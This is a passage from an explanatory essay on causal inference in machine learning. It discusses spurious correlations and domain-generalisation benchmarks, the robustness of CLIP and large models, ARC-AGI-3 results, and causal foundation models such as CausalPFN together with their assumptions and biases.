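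The pattern can mislead if models differ in more than their reliance on the background. Suppose k = −1 in testing and a better model halves the noise in the shape score. With the best weights for the training data, its accuracy rises from 92% to 96% in training and from 50% to 72% in testing. Training and test accuracy are therefore positively related across these two models, although the background lowers the test accuracy of both.

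Natural datasets may contain few reversals because reversals are rare. If so, datasets chosen for their reversals would exaggerate the value of causal methods. But the way a model is used can create the shift. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to detect collapsed lungs from X-rays, many of which showed the chest tube that doctors insert after diagnosis. The tube is missing in patients who haven't been diagnosed, for whom the model would be most useful.

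Causal methods would not necessarily win on better benchmarks, even though misspecification can explain why ERM does well. DomainBed already includes one dataset, Colored MNIST, where the correlation between colour and label clearly reverses in the test domain. According to *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022), no algorithm in DomainBed's official results, including ERM, scored above 10.5% there, although ignoring colour would give up to 75%. The paper's new method scored about 50 points higher, so better results are possible.

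Clinical data gave a similar result when researchers added artificial spurious correlations. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found that domain generalisation methods significantly outperformed ERM only when the correlation was extreme. Even then, they did much worse than ERM trained on data without the added correlation.

### Failures hidden in an average

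Spurious features can do harm in some cases even when a benchmark's average results show none. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched for such cases with a method called OODSelect. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which test examples each model classified correctly. They then used an optimiser to search for a subset of a given size on which models with higher in-domain accuracy tended to have lower accuracy. They checked each subset on models not used to select it.

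The table shows the largest subset they found for each dataset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

| Test data | Test examples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from an unseen hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS photographs | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
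| Wildlife cameras | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

Only the chest X-rays had such a subset covering more than half the test set. The correlation between in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy was 0.86 over all the images and −0.60 in the subset, so the positive trend must come from the remaining quarter of the images.

The optimiser looked for negative correlations, so finding some is unsurprising and less informative than the controls. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and subsets of the most frequently misclassified examples had a correlation near zero, so OODSelect did not simply pick hard cases. The result also held, though less strongly, when the models used for selection and testing had different types of architecture.

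It is harder to show that spurious features are responsible. In the X-ray subset, one group of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs was more common than in the full test set (68% compared with 61%), but this does not show which features the models used. Hospitals may also label borderline images differently. A model that learned the training hospitals' conventions more precisely would then disagree more often with the new hospital's labels, even if it used no spurious features.

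The relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy also depends on how models are trained. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) produced a negative relation by combining spurious features with mislabelled training examples that the models fitted perfectly. When training stopped earlier, the positive relation returned.

The subsets show that average accuracy can be a poor guide for particular patients. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues compared many network architectures and training settings, but not causal predictors, so their results do not show that a causal predictor would do better for those patients.

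### The burden of proof

Nastl and Hardt accept that causal methods might work better on other data, but argue that it is up to proponents to show this with real benchmark datasets where the methods succeed. So far, the replies mostly explain why existing benchmarks are unsuitable instead of supplying such datasets.

Nastl and Hardt also give a reason to expect ordinary training to do well. They argue that if every environment is a positive reweighting of the others, meaning that it contains the same kinds of cases in different proportions, the best classifier in one is also the best in all. This is correct if the weights depend only on the features, but not in general. Suppose 60% of people with certain features have a disease, so the best guess is that such a person has it. If a new environment doubles the weight of the healthy people with those features, the share with the disease falls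 to 43%, and the best guess is that such a person is healthy.

They name some settings where causal methods may succeed. One is image data, where Salaudeen and Koyejo report promising results on wildlife photographs and a modified version of PACS. Another is predicting in-hospital deaths after a change in the clinical information system, which can alter how staff record the same facts.

Their third example is predicting which pneumonia patients would die if treated outside hospital. In one set of hospital records, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than others because doctors treated them more intensively. Sending asthmatic patients home based on this pattern would remove the care that protected them. Restricting the model to causes of death would not solve the problem, because asthma affects the outcome, partly through the treatment it prompts. The analyst has to predict what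 would happen without that treatment, which requires a model of the intervention, not just a list of causal features.

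## Large models trained on broad data without causal objectives

Causal methods have rarely beaten ordinary training on the same data, and ordinary training on much more data is an even stronger challenge. Today's most general AI systems start by learning to predict the next word of a text or to match pictures with captions. They use no causal graph, environment labels or penalty for unstable features, yet they handle many inputs that a model trained on one narrow dataset would get wrong.

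How far the success of large models counts against the causal argument depends on why they succeed. Their training data may be so broad that few inputs are new to them. They may have learned causal structure, or how to look for it, without a causal training objective. Or they may repeat causal facts that people have written down, in which case they should fail where no such facts have been written.

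### Diverse data and familiar cases

OpenAI released CLIP in 2021 after training it on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web. CLIP classifies a picture by choosing the label whose text matches it best, so it needs no labelled examples from the test dataset. It lost much less accuracy than earlier classifiers when tested on sketches or odd viewpoints instead of ordinary photographs.

Researchers call this advantage effective robustness, meaning accuracy on shifted data beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy would predict. If classifiers that score 75% on photographs usually score 40% on drawings, a model that scores 75% on photographs and 60% on drawings has an effective robustness of 20 percentage points.

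CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, including the amount of data, the use of captions and the training loss. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) separated the effects of these factors. One of its training sets paired images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with their original captions. Training on these pairs with CLIP's method did not reproduce CLIP's robustness, but switching to YFCC, a broader collection of Flickr images, changed robustness substantially. The paper concludes that the training distribution is the main cause of CLIP's robustness and that the other factors have little or no effect.

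*Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) also found no benefit from the captions themselves. When the quantity and diversity of data were equal, accurate models trained on captions were less robust than accurate ordinary classifiers. An ordinary network trained on 2.4 million images was about as robust as a CLIP network of similar size trained on 400 million.

Adding more sources does not always help, however. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) compared several web sources of images and captions and found that none was best under every shift. Models trained on a mixture of sources were often less robust than models trained on the best single source.

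In 2024, Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested more directly whether CLIP's results depended on having seen the test styles in training. They removed drawings and other stylised pictures from a large web dataset and trained CLIP models on the photographs that remained. These models did much worse on stylised pictures, so a large part of CLIP's apparent generalisation came from similar training examples.

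This fits the earlier point that ERM can cope with covariate shift when its training data cover the later inputs. Diverse data can also remove a spurious correlation. If cows and camels each appear equally often on grass and on sand, the background no longer predicts the label, so using it does not help ERM reduce the training loss.

This is a good argument against using a causal method if one can collect such data. But broader coverage does not help when the relation between inputs and target changes. In the pneumonia example, asthma would still look protective with a million more hospital records.

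### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

Broad data also contain many records of interventions, such as repair guides, laboratory reports and programmers' discussions that describe what someone changed and what happened next. A model trained on such text is a passive learner, but its data are not purely observational. Records of someone setting X and of someone setting Y would distinguish the three earlier models with the same joint distribution, regardless of who ran the experiments.

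Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, studied whether a passive learner can learn to experiment. They trained agents to imitate an expert who first intervened on the variables of an unfamiliar system to find out what affected what, and then used the results to reach a goal. The agents took no actions of their own during training, but could intervene when tested. They discovered and used causal links that never appeared in the training data, and experimented on new sets of variables.

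Imitation can teach an agent to handle new causal links because the procedure for finding them stays the same. Suppose an expert tries five switches, finds that the third turns on a lamp, and presses the third switch whenever someone asks for light. On a board with wiring it has never seen, an agent that learned to press the third switch will fail, but one that learned to try every switch and then press the one that worked will succeed.

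In a more complex environment, where the agents saw images, natural-language explanations helped them learn such strategies. With explanations, agents could even generalise from training data in which the relevant feature and an irrelevant one always occurred together. Lampinen and colleagues also prompted a language model with a few examples of experiments, along with explanations and reasoning. The model applied the strategy to new cases, although it had been trained only to predict the next word.

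They expect models that also train by acting to develop more robust strategies than models that only learn passively, and their environments were simplified. The result also depends on the agent being able to experiment after deployment. A diagnostic model that receives one scan from a new hospital and must answer immediately can't use a strategy for experimenting.

### Causal statements without a causal model

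Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, argue that large language models "cannot be causal" and suggest why they sometimes appear to be. An ordinary structural causal model (SCM) might have altitude and temperature as variables. The paper defines a meta-SCM as an SCM whose variables encode facts about other SCMs, such as the fact that altitude affects temperature. People who know this fact write sentences that reflect it, so a language model can learn to state it from correlations between words, without any measurements of altitude or temperature.

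Zečević and colleagues conjecture that when language models succeed at causal inference, they are "parrots" reciting causal knowledge from their training data. In the paper's experiments, the models of the time were weak even at reciting this knowledge.

Another result from 2023 shows how hard it can be to tell recall from inference. Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported that GPT-4 identified the cause in 97% of pairs of real variables, outperforming existing causal discovery algorithms. But GPT-4 was given the names of the variables, while the algorithms used only the numerical data. Anyone who knows that altitude affects temperature can answer for that pair from the names alone.

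Causal facts learned from text can still be useful. Medical students learn most of what they know about drugs from books, and can use it to predict what a treatment will do. A model trained on text could also encode a causal model, since the theorem that robust agents encode causal models applies whatever the training method. The parrot hypothesis is more useful as a prediction that language models will fail when the mechanism is new and no text describes it.

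### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, comes close to testing this prediction. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes turn-based games that come without instructions or a stated objective. The agent has to act to find out how each game works and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games.

In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays along with the models' reasoning. In one common failure, labelled "True Local Effect, False World Model", a model understood what a particular action did but drew the wrong conclusion about how the game worked.

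By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The model turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports that in November GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a smaller team won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%, using an open-source system that runs offline.

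These results are strong evidence against the view that current models can only recite causal facts. GPT-6 Astra could not have looked up the game's rules, because it had to discover them by playing. It could have learned general strategies for exploring games from its training data, much as Lampinen and colleagues' agents did, but using such strategies is more than reciting facts.

However, the results don't show that training on text alone is enough. Developers also train today's agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model acts and learns from the consequences, whereas Zečević and colleagues were writing about models trained on text. The scores don't show how much of the improvement came from each kind of training.

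The test measures memory as well as the ability to model a game. The adapted setup preserves the model's earlier reasoning between turns, while the standard one keeps only the notes the model saves. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% on the standard setup and 98.4% on the adapted one, so a large part of the remaining difficulty was retaining earlier reasoning.

Success on ARC-AGI-3 does not require the hardest part of causal inference either. The agent chooses its own actions and observes their effects, so it does not have to account for hidden common causes of a treatment and its outcome, as an analyst of hospital records does. To win, it needs to predict those effects, and the earlier results on agents with many goals showed that a model can do this without being fully causal.

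### Consistency on easy questions

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The questions come in families of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when a model had to answer every variant in a family correctly on every try.

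Random errors alone could produce a fall of this size, so the fall doesn't by itself show that small changes to a question expose a reliance on spurious features. A model that gets each answer right with an independent probability of 97% will get four in a row right only 89% of the time, and longer runs less often still. The consistency score combines retries with variants, so it can't distinguish a model that makes occasional random errors from one that always fails on a particular variant.

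The questions are also harder for models than a random sample of easy questions, because each family grew out of a question that at least one of five models had answered wrongly at least once in four tries. Even so, Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that frontier models made significant progress on the test in the six months before its release.

The exam provides very little evidence about causal structure, because only eight of its 544 questions are about causal or counterfactual reasoning. Errors in visual perception account for 73% of wrong answers, and a model can miscount objects in an image but still understand cause and effect. A correct answer to an everyday causal question could also come from text.

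### Causal foundation models

Some researchers use the large-model approach of pretraining once on very varied data, but with an explicitly causal objective. Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026), in *Causal Foundation Models*, define a causal foundation model as a network pretrained on many causal tasks that can estimate causal quantities from a new dataset without changing its weights. The network takes the dataset as part of its input, much as a language model takes examples in a prompt. Existing models have between 2.7 and 20 million parameters, which makes them tiny compared with language models.

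Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random structural causal model and choose which of its variables will be the treatment T, the outcome Y and the recorded characteristics X.
2. Generate an observational dataset D from it.
3. Replace the equation for the treatment with a fixed value t, and calculate what happens to the outcome.
4. Show the network D and have it predict the result of step 3, then adjust its weights to improve the prediction.

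For a model that predicts the average outcome μₜ(x) of giving treatment t to people with characteristics x, the loss is

−log q(μₜ(x) | x, t, D)

where q is the probability density that the network assigns to the true answer. The network therefore learns to give a range of plausible answers, not just one. The training data have to be simulated because real data never show what would have happened to the same person under the other treatment.

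### What the estimates assume

Suppose half of a hospital's patients are at high risk and the rest are at low risk. A treatment raises the recovery rate from 40% to 50% for high-risk patients and from 80% to 90% for low-risk patients. Doctors give it to 80% of high-risk patients and 20% of low-risk patients. Then 58% of treated patients recover, compared with 72% of untreated ones, so the treatment looks harmful. Comparing patients at the same level of risk and averaging over the two groups gives the true effect, an improvement of ten percentage points.

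A causal foundation model has to learn to make this kind of correction, but it can do so only if the hospital recorded risk. The usual assumptions are:

- **Ignorability:** among people with the same recorded characteristics, who gets the treatment is unrelated to how they would fare with or without it.
- **Positivity:** people with any given characteristics have some chance of getting each treatment.
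- **Stable treatment:** one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome, and the treatment has no hidden versions with different effects. Vaccines often violate the first part, because they also protect people who haven't had them.

The data can't confirm ignorability. Even when positivity holds in principle, there may be very little data from which to estimate an effect. *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026), a simulation study, groups people by eight yes-or-no characteristics. One group contains seven people without the exposure and one with it, so its estimated effect of −0.43 depends on a single exposed person. Some other groups are empty.

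Pretraining does not overcome the limits of identifiability. The three causal models discussed earlier share a joint distribution, but when X is set to 2, the best prediction of Y is 1.6 in one model and 0 in the other two. If a network's training made all three equally likely, its best answer on average would be 0.53, and a larger dataset would not change it. Stith and colleagues cite a proof that the estimates of one such network, CausalPFN, converge to the true effect with more data if and only if that effect is identifiable within the class of simulated systems.

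CausalPFN trains only on systems where the three assumptions hold. Do-PFN also trains on systems with hidden common causes, so that its predictions can reflect more uncertainty. *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) introduced CausalFM, which uses a separate model for each type of problem, including one for instrumental variables. With all three, the user still has to know which assumptions suit the data.

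### Scores against standard estimators

Stith and colleagues compared the three models on a benchmark based on a study of job training and earnings. The benchmark keeps the characteristics of real people but simulates their outcomes, so the true effects are known. The table gives the typical error in the estimated effect for an individual, in thousands of dollars, and the error in the estimated average effect, as a percentage of its true size. CPS and PSID are the two surveys that supplied the comparison groups.

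| Method | Individual error, CPS | Individual error, PSID | Average error, CPS | Average error, PSID | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 8.97 | 14.00 | 17% | 24% | 18 s |
| Do-PFN | 11.96 | 20.20 | 88% | 89% | 115 s |
| CausalFM | 12.34 | 22.27 | 94% | 95% | 31 s |
| T-learner | 9.04 | 13.65 | 28% | 4% | 1,803 s |
| Inverse probability weighting | – | – | 15% | 8% | – |

The T-learner fits one model to treated people and another to untreated people, then subtracts the second model's predictions from the first's. Inverse probability weighting gives more weight to people who received a treatment that was unlikely for them, and estimates only the average effect.

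CausalPFN estimated individual effects about as well as the carefully tuned T-learner, even though it had never trained on these data. (Cresswell also helped to develop CausalPFN.) The other two models did much worse, with average errors only slightly below the 100% that a method would get by always predicting no effect. Stith and colleagues attribute this to the models systematically shrinking effects towards zero.

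The difference in speed partly reflects the tuning time the researchers allowed, which was 900 seconds for each component of the standard methods. The T-learner has two components, so tuning accounts for nearly all of its 1,803 seconds. The benchmark also guarantees ignorability, since its simulated outcomes depend only on recorded characteristics and the treatment. It therefore doesn't test how the methods perform when there are hidden common causes, as there often are in real observational data.

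### Biases from simulated training data

Several studies have found errors that come from the choice of simulated systems. Stith and colleagues report that Valentyn Melnychuk and colleagues found biased estimates of average effects in some causal foundation models, apparently because the models' training systems contained too little confounding. Melnychuk's group also proposed a correction. Another group studied the errors that arise when a user includes a variable that the treatment has already affected, such as blood pressure measured after a patient takes a drug.

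The models' uncertainty estimates can also be wrong. One study found signs that CausalPFN's intervals contain the true value less often than they should, although it is unclear whether the researchers had calibrated the model first. *Unit-level aggregation breaks coverage in causal foundation models* (2026) points out that averaging estimates for individuals can make the population estimate look too certain if the individual errors are related. Suppose the estimate for each of 10,000 people has a typical error of 1. If the errors are independent, the average has a typical error of 0.01, but if everyone shares the same error, it is still 1.

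Similar networks that infer a whole causal graph from a dataset also perform poorly on unfamiliar cases. Stith and colleagues report that CSIvA, an early example, generalised poorly to kinds of causal structure absent from its training, and that training on a wider variety helped. As with CLIP, performance depends on how well the training data cover the cases the network is used on. Researchers could test this for CLIP by changing the images, but Stith and colleagues know of no published research on the quality of the simulated systems used to train causal foundation models.
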